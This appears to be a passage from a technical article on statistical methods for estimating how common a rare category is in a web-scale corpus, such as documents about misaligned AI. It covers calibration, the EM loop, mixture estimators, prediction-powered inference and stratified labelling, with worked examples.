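| About X% | Both error rates, the false-positive rate very precisely | Within a fifth of the truth, from about 600,000 non-members |
| X points more than another corpus | Both raw rates, and the same error rates in both corpora | 0.19 to 0.21 points more |
| X times as much as another corpus | The same, plus a very precise false-positive rate | At least 1.5 times as much, with no upper limit |
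| Rising over time | Raw rates for each year, and error rates checked each year | Nothing, if the false-positive rate may have risen from 0.50% to 0.68% |

An upper bound on the prevalence θ doesn't require knowing the false-positive rate, because θ can't exceed p / Se. The classifier flagged 180 of the 200 members, so the exact interval puts the sensitivity at 85% or higher and the prevalence at no more than 0.5895% / 0.85 = 0.69%. The strict threshold gives a much lower bound even though the classifier misses more members, because it removes most of the false alarms. If it flagged 120 of the 200 members, the sensitivity would be at least 53% and the prevalence at most 0.15%. Both bounds could be too low if the 200 members were easy to find, because the true sensitivity would then be lower.

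A lower bound above zero has to rule out that all the flags are false. With the correction formula, this takes about 17,000 labelled non-members at the original threshold, and even then the lower bound would be close to zero. Reading 1,000 flagged documents takes far less labelling, because each confirmed member certainly exists. Labellers would expect to find 153 members in this audit, which implies at least 77,000 in the corpus. Similarly, the 956 confirmed cases in Santa Clara County gave a lower bound of about 0.05% of residents. Gelman and Carpenter suggest retesting the positives in future surveys, which would serve the same purpose as reading the flagged documents.

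A point estimate from the correction formula is the claim that needs the most data. To estimate a prevalence of 0.1% with a 95% interval of plus or minus a fifth of that value, the researcher must know the false-positive rate to within about 0.02 percentage points. Even if the sensitivity is known exactly, that takes about 600,000 non-members at the original threshold and 53,000 at the strict one.

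Comparisons are easier in one respect. If two corpora share the same error rates, then

θ₂ − θ₁ = (p₂ − p₁) / (Se − FPR)

Subtracting one corpus's flagged rate from the other's cancels the false-positive floor. Dividing the raw difference of 0.179 points by any plausible slope gives between 0.19 and 0.21 points. The researcher can be confident of this difference without knowing whether the first corpus contains any documents of the rare kind. *Checking individuals and sampling populations with imperfect tests* (2020) makes the same point about disease surveys, where uncertainty about a test's error rates shifts all the results together.

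The ratio of the two prevalences is (p₂ − FPR) / (p₁ − FPR), which depends on the false-positive rate but not on the sensitivity. The ratio is 1.5 if the false-positive rate is 0.24% and 3 if it is 0.5%, the true rate, and it grows without limit as the false-positive rate approaches p₁, 0.59%. So the data can support the claim that the second prevalence is 0.2 percentage points higher than the first, but not that it is three times as high.

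Checking the assumption that the two corpora have equal error rates requires labels from both. If labellers read 2,000 non-members from each corpus and the researcher corrects each corpus with its own false-positive rate, the smallest difference that can be distinguished from zero is 0.41 points, twice the true difference.

The assumption is weakest for trends. People probably write more about AI each year, so the false-positive rate would rise in the same years that researchers expect the prevalence to rise, and they could not use the raw rates to separate the two.

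Labelling flagged documents from each year or corpus avoids most of this problem, because the labellers remove the false alarms. After labelling 1,000 random flagged documents from each of the two imaginary corpora, the researcher would estimate that the classifier correctly flagged 77,000 to 104,000 members in the first and 247,000 to 293,000 in the second. The ratio of members in the second corpus to members in the first would be between 2.4 and 3.8, as long as the classifier misses the same share of members in both.

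## Estimating prevalence from calibrated scores

The calculations so far treat every flagged document alike. With a threshold of 0.5, pages that score 0.51 and 0.99 each count as one flag, and a page that scores 0.49 is not flagged. Researchers can use the differences between scores by working with the scores directly.

### Averaging the scores

A score is calibrated if, among documents that score s, a fraction s belong to the category. Suppose a classifier gives calibrated scores to 1,000 documents:

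| Score | Documents | Expected members |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 900 | 9 |
| 0.20 | 80 | 16 |
| 0.75 | 20 | 15 |

The collection has 40 expected members among its 1,000 documents, so its estimated prevalence is 4%. Each entry in the last column is the score times the number of documents, so the column adds up to the sum of all the scores. Dividing that sum by 1,000 gives the average score, so the estimated prevalence is the average score. This works for any set of calibrated scores, and the method is known as probabilistic classify and count. Counting only the documents that score above 0.5 would have given 2%.

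Calibration is relative to a population. If 40 of 1,000 documents were of the rare kind, a program that gave every document a score of 0.04 would be perfectly calibrated on them. Its average score would equal the true prevalence, even though it couldn't distinguish between documents. On a collection with a different prevalence, it would still estimate 4%.

Any error in the average score produces an equal error in the estimate. If the scores in the imaginary corpus are 0.001 too high on average, the estimate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%. If they are 0.001 too low, it falls to zero. Expected calibration error, the usual summary of calibration, is too coarse to rule out errors of this size. To compute it, documents are sorted into bins by score, and the gaps between the average score and the share of members in each bin are averaged. A value of 0.01 would look good in most applications, but it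 would allow an estimate of 1.1% when the true prevalence is 0.1%.

The same requirement applies to language models that state a probability in words. If a model asked for a whole-number percentage answers "1%" for every recipe and sports report, its average will be at least 1%, ten times the true prevalence of 0.1%, even if its answers rank the documents perfectly. Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, include language models among the ready-made classifiers that social scientists use for such estimates. They advise never estimating prevalence with a classifier trained on different data without collecting some human labels. For a category this rare, a few labels won't show whether the model's probabilities are good enough. The average error is the average score minus the prevalence, so measuring it on random documents takes almost as many labels as measuring the prevalence itself.

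### Scores learned at another base rate

Developers usually calibrate a classifier on a labelled set with a much larger share of members than the corpus has. The constructed classifier only flags or doesn't flag a document, so we can treat it as having two possible scores. On a balanced set, 99.4% of flagged documents and 9.1% of unflagged ones are members, so the calibrated scores are 0.994 and 0.091.

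Averaging these scores over the imaginary corpus gives a prevalence of 9.7%, nearly a hundred times the true value and much worse than the raw count's 0.59%. Almost all of the excess comes from the 99.4 million unflagged documents, which at a score of 0.091 each add about nine million to the estimated number of members.

Bayes' rule corrects a score for a change in the base rate. If the calibration set had prevalence ω and the corpus has prevalence θ, the corrected odds are

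[s / (1 − s)] × [θ / (1 − θ)] / [ω / (1 − ω)]

A score of 0.9 from a balanced set means odds of 9 to 1. In a corpus with one member per 999 non-members, the odds become 9 to 999, which is a probability of about 0.9%. Other scores shrink as follows:

| Score on a balanced set | Probability at a prevalence of 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 9% |
| 0.999 | 50% |

This correction changes the constructed classifier's two scores to 15.3% and 0.01%, and their average over the corpus is exactly 0.1%. But the formula contains θ, the prevalence being estimated, so it gives the right answer only if θ is already known.

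The correction also requires prior probability shift.

### Fitting the calibration curve

Few classifiers produce calibrated scores before they are adjusted, so researchers label a sample and fit a curve that converts each raw score into a probability. Wu and Resnick describe several ways to do this.

**Binning** divides the scores into ranges and uses the share of labelled members in each range as the probability for every document in it.

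**Isotonic regression** adds the rule that the probability can't fall as the score rises. Suppose five bins, ordered from lowest to highest score, have 200 labelled documents each and contain 0, 2, 1, 5 and 40 members. The second bin has a higher share than the third (1% against 0.5%), so the method merges them and gives both 0.75%.

**Platt scaling** fits a smooth S-shaped curve, 1 / (1 + e^−(as + b)), where s is the raw score and the labelled sample determines a and b.

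Calibration for a rare category is hardest at the lowest scores, because nearly all documents score there but almost none of the labelled members do. As in the audit, a random sample of 2,000 documents that the constructed classifier left unflagged would usually contain no members. If the sample contains none, binning assigns every unflagged document a probability of zero, and the estimate misses all 10,000 members among them.

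Isotonic regression has the same weakness. It gives a probability of zero to every score below that of the lowest-scoring labelled member.

Platt scaling never gives exactly zero, because it extends the curve from higher scores into the region with no labelled members. But the result depends on the shape of the curve. Suppose the unflagged documents all have raw scores near zero, where the formula reduces to 1 / (1 + e^−b). With b = −9 the curve implies about 12,000 members among them, and with b = −7 about 91,000. A sample of 2,000 would contain 0.2 members on average if b = −9 and 1.8 if b = −7, so it would often fail to show which value is right.

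Whether the curve has a term like b also matters. Temperature scaling, a popular method for neural networks, adjusts how extreme the probabilities are but has no such term. In *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) found that on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, average predictions were further from the true class proportions after temperature scaling than after methods with a separate constant for each class. A Platt curve fitted by maximum likelihood avoids this problem on its own labelled sample, because fitting b makes the average probability equal the sample's share of members.

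### The adjusted score average

One way around the base rate is to correct the average score in the same way that adjusted classify and count corrects the raw positive rate. If members score m₁ on average and non-members m₀, the corpus average is θ·m₁ + (1 − θ)·m₀, so

θ = (average score − m₀) / (m₁ − m₀)

Bella and colleagues proposed this method in 2010. The scores don't need to be calibrated, as long as each class has the same average score in the corpus as in the labelled data.

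With the balanced-set scores, the constructed classifier's members average 0.904, its non-members 0.0958 and the corpus 0.0966, so the formula gives a prevalence of 0.0008 / 0.808, or 0.1%. Non-members' scores raise the corpus average just as false positives raise a raw count, so a researcher has to measure the non-members' average, m₀, as precisely as the false positive rate. If m₀ comes from 2,000 labelled non-members, the standard error of the estimate is 0.18 percentage points. This is the same as for adjusted classify and count, because a two-valued score contains no more information than a flag. Finer scores can reduce the error, but only if they separate the classes better.

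### The expectation-maximisation loop

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker published another solution in 2002, which is the SLD method that did well on the LeQua product reviews. It starts with a guess at the prevalence and repeatedly improves it:

1. Start with the prevalence of the calibration set.
2. Use Bayes' rule to correct every document's original score to the current estimate of the prevalence.
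3. Average the corrected scores. The result is the new estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

If the estimate is right, the corrected scores are calibrated on the corpus, so their average returns the same number and the loop stops. Here are the first two rounds for the constructed classifier:

| Round | Prevalence at the start | Flagged documents' score | Unflagged documents' score | New prevalence |
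|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.994 | 0.091 | 9.7% |
| 2 | 9.7% | 0.951 | 0.011 | 1.6% |

In the first round, the guess equals the calibration set's prevalence, so the scores don't change. In the second, the unflagged documents' score falls to about a ninth of its previous value. The next three rounds give 0.60%, 0.37% and 0.27%. The estimate then approaches 0.1% slowly, getting within 10% of that value after about 20 rounds. Stopping once the estimate changes by less than 0.1 percentage points would give 0.27%, so rare categories need a much stricter stopping rule.

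Alexandari and colleagues proved that the likelihood (the probability of the observed scores, as a function of the prevalence) has no false peaks where the loop could settle. They also found that the starting prevalence should be the average calibrated score on the labelled set rather than the share of members in it. If the loop starts from the share of members and the scores are biased, it moves away from the right answer even when the corpus has the same prevalence as the labelled set.

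Tasche proved that the loop, given accurate inputs, recovers the true prevalence under prior probability shift, as adjusted classify and count does. The loop also works when the documents within each class change, as long as every kind of document keeps the same ratio of its frequency among members to its frequency among non-members. Adjusted classify and count can fail in that case.

The method's main weakness is that it depends on calibration. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) states that the loop converges to the true prevalence only if the classifier is completely calibrated, and that weaker forms of calibration aren't enough. For a rare category, a tiny error in the highest scores can ruin the estimate. The constructed classifier's flagged documents should score 0.9945 on the balanced set. If the calibration curve gave them 0.9935, the loop would converge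 to zero, and if it gave them 0.9955, the estimate would be 0.2%. On a balanced set, scores of 0.9935, 0.9945 and 0.9955 correspond to odds of 152, 180 and 220 to 1, so the difference between them comes from the measured false-positive rate.

*Minimising quantifier variance under prior probability shift* (Tasche, 2021) gives the condition for a zero estimate. Each document has a ratio, which is the probability of its score among members divided by the probability of that score among non-members. If the average ratio over the corpus is 1 or less, the maximum likelihood estimate is zero. With the correct error rates, the average for the imaginary corpus is 1.16. If the researcher measured the false-positive rate as 0.6%, the average would be 0.98 and the estimate would be zero. The adjusted count gives a prevalence of −0.01% from the same inputs. Because the loop never returns a negative number,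 averaging its estimates over many corpora gives the same upward bias as averaging clipped ones.

### Fitting the corpus as a mixture

Instead of correcting individual scores, a researcher can compare the whole distribution of scores in the corpus with the distributions for members and non-members. Combining the constructed classifier's two thresholds gives three score bands:

| Score band | Members | Non-members | Imaginary corpus |
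|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 0.02% | 0.08% |
| Middle | 30% | 0.48% | 0.51% |
| Low | 10% | 99.50% | 99.41% |

The corpus column is a blend of the other two, with weight θ on the members. The method tries many values of θ and keeps the one whose blend is closest to the observed column. A common measure of closeness is the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the shares and so gives small bands more weight than comparing the shares directly would.

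The high band holds most of the information about prevalence. If the corpus had no members, the high band's share of documents would fall from 0.08% to 0.02%, while the middle band's share would fall only from 0.51% to 0.48%. A histogram that merged the two bands would lose the clear contrast in the high band.

A mixture estimator doesn't need a classifier at all. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, estimated what share of the text in reviews of AI conference papers came from a language model or had been substantially modified by one. They used the following procedure:

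1. Collect reviews from before ChatGPT's release, which people must have written, and have a language model write reviews of papers from the same instructions.
2. For each adjective, calculate the share of human sentences and the share of AI sentences that contain it.
3. Calculate the probability of each sentence in the new reviews under the human distribution, P, and the AI distribution, Q. For each, multiply together the probabilities of every adjective that the sentence contains and of the absence of every adjective that it doesn't.
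4. Find the AI share α that makes the new reviews most probable, which means maximising the sum over sentences of log[(1 − α)·P + α·Q].

Suppose an adjective appears in 0.1% of human sentences and 3.5% of AI sentences. If it appears in 0.44% of the new sentences, the AI share is 10%, because 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 3.5% = 0.44%. The full method removes technical terms, then combines the evidence from all the remaining adjectives.

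Liang and colleagues estimated that between 6.5% and 16.9% of the review text at four conferences was written or substantially modified by AI. Their estimate was 10.6% for ICLR 2024 and 16.9% for EMNLP 2023. They found no significant sign of AI use in reviews for Nature family journals.

Liang (2026), in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, reports that the estimates were off by less than 2.4 percentage points on test mixtures with a known AI share. The estimated share was close to zero for reviews from before ChatGPT. Three detectors that classify individual texts gave nearly the same estimate whatever the true share was, as one would expect from classifiers that flag AI and human text at similar rates.

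The method would be much harder to use for documents about misaligned AI. An error of 2.4 percentage points is 24 times a prevalence of 0.1%. Liang and colleagues could also use text from before ChatGPT's release as a large sample with no members, and check that their estimate for it was near zero. Stories about rogue AI are older than the web, so no period of the web is free of them. A researcher would have to label a large sample of non-members by hand or accept that the sample contained some members.

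### How the methods compare

In *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy*, Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch (2025) compared a dozen methods, including their own, Precise Quantifier. Precise Quantifier sorts scores into eight bands and uses a Bayesian model to estimate the prevalence together with the shares of members and non-members that fall in each band. Its intervals therefore include the uncertainty in the labelled data.

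In their simulations, they drew members' and non-members' features from two overlapping normal distributions. They trained a classifier on 1,000 items and, in the basic setting, gave the estimators another 1,000 labelled items, half of them members. For each setting they generated 1,010 test sets, ten at each whole-percent prevalence from 0% to 100%. They also tested the methods on product and film reviews and on predicting which HIV strains resist two antibodies.

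When the classifier's AUC (the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member) was at least 0.86, Precise Quantifier gave the narrowest 90% intervals, and they still contained the true prevalence at least 90% of the time. The expectation-maximisation loop with calibrated scores had the second-narrowest intervals. Its average error was similar to Precise Quantifier's in the simulations and lower on several of the real datasets.

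Precise Quantifier's advantage in the simulations depended on having a labelled set more than half the size of the test set. With 250 labelled reviews and test sets of 1,000, the loop was at least as precise on two of the three review collections. Labels are far scarcer in a web-scale corpus, where 2,000 labels for 100 million documents is one for every 50,000. The simulated test sets also included no prevalence between 0% and 1%.

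Igiraneza and colleagues also tested scores that were badly calibrated but still ranked documents in the right order, by pushing all the scores towards 1. Methods that used score bands of fixed width became less accurate, and their intervals contained the true prevalence less often. Precise Quantifier was unaffected when each band held an equal number of labelled items, because the bands then depended only on the ranking.

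Some researchers have suggested that a mediocre classifier is good enough for estimating totals, since individual errors can cancel. Tasche's 2021 paper tests this idea for the maximum likelihood estimate, the one that the expectation-maximisation loop computes. With n documents, its standard error is approximately

θ(1 − θ) / √(n × variance of the true membership probabilities)

A classifier that separates the classes well gives some documents high probabilities and others low ones, so the variance of the probabilities is large and the error is small. Tasche relates the error to the Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome (1 for members, 0 for others). The error is smaller when the features allow a lower Brier score.

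He also calculated the error of an estimator that works like the adjusted score average. These are the standard errors, in percentage points, for 100 documents at a prevalence of 20%:

| AUC | Adjusted average | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 10.8 | 10.2 |
| 0.86 | 7.8 | 7.1 |
| 0.92 | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| 0.98 | 5.2 | 4.6 |

Improving the classifier helps a lot when it is weak and less when it is already good. With a random sample of 100, even a perfect classifier would leave an error of 4.0 points, because the number of members in the sample varies. Tasche found that maximum likelihood has the largest advantage when the classes differ greatly in size.

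These calculations assume unlimited labelled data, which Tasche calls a severe restriction. For the imaginary corpus of 100 million documents, his formula gives a standard error below 0.001 percentage points, which is negligible compared with the error from having only a few thousand labels.

### Carrying the scores to another corpus

Researchers often label documents from one corpus and want prevalence estimates for others, such as later crawls. Wu and Resnick divide this work into two phases. In the calibration phase, the researcher labels a sample from a base corpus, fits the calibration curve, and applies it to the scores of the whole base corpus to estimate the prevalence and the distribution of scores within each class. In the extrapolation phase, the researcher runs the classifier on a new corpus without collecting new labels, and has to assume that something learned from the base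 corpus still holds.

One option is to assume that the calibration curve is stable, so a document with a given score is equally likely to be a member in both corpora. The estimate is then the average calibrated score in the new corpus. The other option is to assume that the score distribution within each class is stable, as under prior probability shift, and to use a mixture method or an adjusted count.

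The choice between assuming a stable calibration curve and assuming stable class distributions can matter more than anything else in the analysis. With the first imaginary corpus as the base, flagged documents have a 15.3% chance of being members and unflagged ones 0.01%. The classifier flags 0.77% of the second imaginary corpus. Assuming a stable curve gives an estimate of 0.13%, while assuming stable class distributions gives 0.3%. The 0.3% estimate is right if the new corpus has three times as many stories about rogue AI but is otherwise the same, and the 0.13% estimate is right if it has more text about AI of every kind, in the same mix as before. We can't tell which of these happened from the classifier's scores alone.

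Assuming a stable calibration curve also limits the range of possible estimates. If every document in a corpus portrayed AI as misaligned, the classifier would flag 90% of them, but the average calibrated score would be only 13.7%. Assuming stable class distributions instead magnifies changes in the scores and can push estimates to 0% or 100%.

Wu and Resnick simulated both situations, with a strong and a weak classifier. Each base and target dataset had 20,000 items, and they labelled up to 200 items from each tenth of the score range:

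| What stayed stable | Classifier | True prevalence | Estimate assuming stable class distributions | Estimate assuming a stable curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class distributions | Strong | 60.0% | 60.2% | 52.6% |
| Class distributions | Weak | 60.0% | 60.5% | 23.9% |
| Calibration curve | Strong | 59.7% | 63.1% | 58.2% |
| Calibration curve | Weak | 33.4% | 98.0% | 33.3% |

Even the weak classifier gave good estimates when the assumption was right. When it was wrong, the strong classifier's estimates were off by 3 to 7 points and the weak classifier's by 36 to 65. A strong classifier therefore provides some protection against a wrong assumption, which the researcher may not be able to detect.

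They then estimated the share of toxic comments on news stories on Reddit, Twitter/X and YouTube for each week of 2022, using Perspective API, which scores text for toxicity. Five crowdworkers labelled each of about 1,150 comments per platform from August 2021. Averaging the raw scores gave estimates far above the calibrated ones on all three platforms. The results under the two assumptions also differed by much more than the sampling uncertainty. Towards the end of the year, Twitter/X appeared more toxic than Reddit if the calibration curve was assumed stable, but less toxic if the class distributions were.

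In May 2022 the service changed, and many comments began to receive much lower scores. Wu and Resnick fitted a separate calibration curve for each version. With those curves, the average calibrated scores changed little after the switch, while the mixture estimates dropped sharply. They consider a sudden, lasting fall in toxicity unlikely, so they take this as a sign that a stable curve was the better assumption for their data. Scores from a commercial language model used as a classifier may also shift whenever the provider updates it.

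Wu and Resnick suggest choosing between the assumptions by asking how the labels arise. If the category comes first and shapes the text, as when a buyer likes a product and then writes a review, stable class distributions are more plausible. If readers judge text that is already written, as with toxicity, a stable calibration curve is more plausible. Text about misaligned AI fits both descriptions. A novelist may decide to write about a rogue machine and choose words to suit, but labellers decide from the words whether the novel counts as text about misaligned AI.

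The calibration curve can differ between crawls even when readers always judge the same text in the same way. For example, the documents that score 0.3 might be mostly rogue-AI stories told in ordinary words in one crawl and mostly machine learning papers in another, so their chance of membership would be very different. Multicalibration, which calibrates scores within many overlapping groups of documents, aims to reduce this problem.

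Wu and Resnick propose two checks. Researchers can repeat the analysis with an independent classifier and prefer the assumption under which the two classifiers agree. They can also label a second sample from one of the new corpora and see whether the calibration curve or the class distributions stayed the same. For a category that makes up 0.1% of documents, the second check requires enough labelled documents to detect small changes in the false-positive rate.

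## Getting more from each label: stratified samples and prediction-powered inference

However good the scores are, someone has to label documents to check them, and labels are the expensive part. Suppose a researcher wants to estimate the imaginary corpus's prevalence of 0.1% to within a fifth, so that the 95% interval runs from 0.08% to 0.12%. Because the corpus is so large, nearly all the error comes from the labelled sample. The number of labels needed varies enormously with the method:

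| Method | Original threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted classify and count | 607,000 | 117,000 |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | 487,000 | 58,000 |
| Random audit, no classifier | 96,000 | 96,000 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 83,000 | 53,000 |
| Audit of flagged and unflagged documents separately | 14,000 | 40,000 |

The first four rows assume that the researcher labels a simple random sample of the corpus. The last row assumes separate random samples of flagged and unflagged documents. All the figures come from large-sample formulas and assume correct labels.

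A margin of 0.02 percentage points is 1.96 standard errors, so the standard error must be about 0.0102 points, or 0.000102 as a proportion. Each method's squared standard error is v/n, where n is the number of labels and v is a variance that depends on the method, so each method needs v / 0.000102² labels.

### When the classifier makes the estimate worse

The random audit ignores the classifier. The researcher labels n random documents and reports the share that are members, so v = θ(1 − θ), or 0.000999. The audit requires 96,000 labels, of which about 96 would be members. A count of that size has a standard deviation of about 10, and 1.96 times that is about a fifth of the count.

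Adjusted classify and count needs six times as many labels. If the researcher measures both error rates on one random sample, then

v = [(1 − θ)·FPR(1 − FPR) + θ·Se(1 − Se)] / (Se − FPR)²

which is 0.0063 for the constructed classifier. Nearly all of it comes from false alarms. At the strict threshold there are far fewer of those, and more than half of the error comes from the sensitivity, because 117,000 random documents contain only about 117 members to measure it on.

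The adjusted count does so badly here because it uses the labelled documents only to measure the classifier's error rates. When the labelled sample is random, the share of members in it is already an estimate of the prevalence, but the formula doesn't use it. An advantage of the adjusted count is that its labelled members and non-members can come from separate collections, while the other methods in the table need random samples from the corpus itself.

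### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference in 2023. It starts with the classifier's raw rate for the whole corpus and corrects it by the average error in a random labelled sample:

estimate = p + average of (label − flag)

The label is 1 for a member and 0 for a non-member, and the flag is 1 if the classifier flags the document and 0 otherwise. A false alarm therefore contributes −1 to the sum, a missed member contributes +1, and a correctly classified document contributes 0.

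In 10,000 random documents from the imaginary corpus, the researcher would expect 50 false alarms and one missed member. The correction is (1 − 50) / 10,000, or −0.49 percentage points, and adding it to the raw rate of 0.59% gives 0.1%. The estimate is right on average however bad the classifier is, because the random sample directly measures the classifier's net error.

The corrected estimate can still be very imprecise. The correction depends on counting about 51 errors, and that count typically varies by 7. The same 10,000 documents contain about 10 members, and that count typically varies by only 3. Ignoring the classifier and counting the members would therefore give less than half the chance error.

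Plain prediction-powered inference is better than a random audit only if the classifier makes fewer mistakes than there are members, which roughly means its precision must be above 50%. The constructed classifier has a precision of 15.3% at the original threshold and 75% at the strict one, which is why the table shows the method needing 487,000 labels at the original threshold and 58,000 at the strict one.

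*PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that survey statisticians have had this estimator since the 1970s. They called it the difference estimator and used it to combine census records on a whole population with interviews of a few people. The method's guarantee comes from choosing at random which documents to label. The same classifier must also score both the corpus and the labelled sample. A researcher who trains the classifier on the labelled sample needs a variant called Cross-PPI, which splits the sample so that no document is used to correct a classifier trained on that document.

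Mozer also describes a mistake in comparing two corpora. If a researcher pools their labels and corrects both estimates by the average error in the pool, the correction cancels when one estimate is subtracted from the other. This leaves the difference in raw rates, which is misleading whenever the classifier's error rates differ between the corpora. Adding more labels to the pool would not help. Each corpus needs its own correction, estimated from its own labelled documents.

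### Giving each flag its proper weight

Plain prediction-powered inference counts every flag as a whole member until the sample shows otherwise. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic proposed a tuned version in *PPI++* (2023), which starts from the sample's own share of members and uses the classifier for a smaller adjustment:

estimate = sample's share of members + λ·(p − sample's share of flagged documents)

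Setting λ = 1 gives the plain method, and λ = 0 gives the random audit. The best λ for a very large corpus is the covariance of labels and flags divided by the variance of the flags. Chen and colleagues show that, for yes-or-no flags, this equals the precision minus the share of members among unflagged documents. In the constructed example it is 0.153 − 0.0001, or about 0.15.

Suppose a random sample of 10,000 documents contains 12 members and 69 flagged documents. At the raw rate, we would expect about 59 flagged documents, so the sample has 10 too many by chance. The estimate from the random audit alone would be 0.12%. The plain method subtracts one member for each extra flag, which gives 0.02%. The tuned method subtracts 0.15 of a member for each, because only 15% of flagged documents are members, and gives 0.105%.

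With the best λ, the variance v is θ(1 − θ)(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between labels and flags. This is never larger than the random audit's variance. In the constructed example, ρ² is only 0.14, so tuning reduces the number of labels from 96,000 to 83,000. At the strict threshold, ρ² is 0.45 and the number falls to 53,000.

### Two families of methods compared

Chen and colleagues compared corrections based on error rates with prediction-powered ones, assuming that the labelled documents are a random sample and that the classifier's sensitivity and false-positive rate are constant. They proved that for very large samples the plain prediction-powered estimate has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimate, unless the classifier is perfect, and that the tuned estimate's variance is smaller still. For yes-or-no labels, the tuned estimate has the smallest variance any standard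 method can achieve with this kind of data, as does maximum likelihood, which fits the prevalence and both error rates at once.

A researcher who labels a simple random sample of documents therefore needs at least 83,000 labels for the constructed classifier at its original threshold.

Further simulations used 2,000 items at prevalences from 10% to 90%, with classifiers that were right 60% to 80% of the time on each class. The tuned method's intervals were typically 35–55% narrower than the plain method's. With the weakest classifier, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the tuned ones.

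Their test on real data used votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two AI models. They estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as the classifiers and people's votes on a random 10% of the comparisons. These are the average widths of the 90% intervals:

| Method | Width |
|---|---|
| Tuned prediction-powered, maximum likelihood | 0.27–0.30 |
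| Plain prediction-powered | 0.35–0.44 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.76–0.96 |

The comparison does not include an estimate from the human votes alone. Each test had 41 to 49 human votes, for which the textbook formula gives an interval about 0.23 to 0.26 wide. The language models therefore seem to have added nothing here, which isn't surprising, since some of them were barely better than guessing.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, try to improve on the tuned method by accepting a small bias. They use maximum likelihood but restrict the classifier's two error rates to 75% credible intervals computed from the labelled sample. This stops the fit from drifting to extreme error rates when labels are scarce. The method assumes that the labelled and unlabelled items are random samples from the same source.

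In tests on a language model's errors in classifying toxic comments and on unsafe answers from another model, the method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of the tuned prediction-powered method, roughly the improvement expected from a tenth more labels. A version that fits each band of the classifier's confidence separately reduced the error by up to 30%, mostly when there were few labels.

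The advantage disappears in large samples, because more labels reduce the variance but not the bias from a wrong range. Shen and colleagues also find that when cases are rare, almost all of the bias comes from a wrong false-positive rate. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a one-point error in the false-positive rate shifts the estimate 999 times as much as a one-point error in sensitivity.

For a rare category in a huge corpus, the restriction could make the estimate worse. Suppose 10,000 random documents from the imaginary corpus include 10 members, nine of them flagged, and 62 false alarms instead of the expected 50. At least that many false alarms would occur by chance about one time in twenty. The 75% range for the false-positive rate would start at 0.54%, above the true 0.5%. Since the raw rate is 0.59%, the method could not return a prevalence above about 0.07%, even though 0.1% of the sample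 are members. Shen and colleagues used prevalences between 40% and 60% in their synthetic tests, and they warn that a severe imbalance leaves the model poorly determined when the sample has few examples of the smaller class.

### Reading flagged and unflagged documents separately

A random sample wastes labels. Of the 83,000 documents that the tuned method needs, only about 490 are flagged, although flagged documents include nine-tenths of the members. Stratified sampling, in which the researcher chooses how many flagged and unflagged documents to label, can do much better.

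Let W be a group's share of the corpus and π the share of its documents that are members. The prevalence is the sum of W·π over the groups, and the variance of its estimate is the sum of

W²·π(1 − π) / n

where n is the number of labels in that group. One more label in a group reduces its term by about W²·π(1 − π) / n². If this reduction were larger in one group than in another, the researcher could gain by moving a label there, so at the best split it must be equal in all groups. The number of labels in each group should therefore be proportional to W·σ, where σ = √[π(1 − π)]. Mozer traces this rule to a 1934 paper by the statistician Jerzy Neyman. For the constructed classifier it gives:

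| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Share of corpus, W | 0.59% | 99.41% |
| Share that are members, π | 15.3% | 0.01% |
| σ | 0.360 | 0.010 |
| W·σ | 0.0021 | 0.0100 |
| Labels | 2,460 | 11,580 |
| Members the labellers would expect to find | 376 | 1.2 |

More than four-fifths of the labels go to the unflagged documents, where labellers find almost no members. When members are a small part of a group, W·σ is approximately proportional to the square root of the product of the group's size and its number of members. The unflagged group has a ninth as many members as the flagged group but 169 times as many documents, so its W·σ is between four and five times as large.

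The total of 14,000 labels is a seventh of what a random audit needs. The split between the groups doesn't have to be exact. Putting half the labels in each group would raise the total to about 20,000, and putting nine-tenths in the unflagged group would raise it to about 15,000.

The strict threshold helps the other methods but makes the two-group audit worse. It leaves 40,000 members among the unflagged documents instead of 10,000, so the researcher needs 40,000 labels. For this audit, a classifier that misses few members is more useful than one that produces few false positives.

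The figure of 14,000 is also too optimistic, because the formula assumes that the number of finds is roughly normally distributed, and the expected number among the unflagged documents is only 1.2. About three samples in ten would contain none. In those samples, the textbook interval would typically run from about 0.082% to 0.098%, which is narrow but excludes the true 0.1%. For a reliable upper margin of about a fifth, the researcher would need roughly 30,000 unflagged documents, enough to expect about three finds, and 2,500 flagged ones. That is still only a third of the random audit's total.

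### More than two groups

The same rule works for any number of score bands. Splitting the flagged documents into the high and middle bands reduces the theoretical total only from 14,000 to 12,700, because most of the cost is in the unflagged group. Splitting that group helps more. Suppose, as before, that one million near misses contain 6,000 of the 10,000 missed members:

| Band | Documents | Members | Labels | Expected finds |
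|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 79,980 | 60,000 | 290 | 215 |
| Middle | 509,520 | 30,000 | 990 | 58 |
| Near misses | 1,000,000 | 6,000 | 640 | 4 |
| Everything else | 98,410,500 | 4,000 | 5,180 | 0.2 |

The formula now gives a total of only about 7,100 labels because it assumes that the last band holds just 4,000 members. The researcher can't know this without labelling many more documents from that band. Four in five samples of this size would contain no members from it, and in that case the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 57,000 members there.

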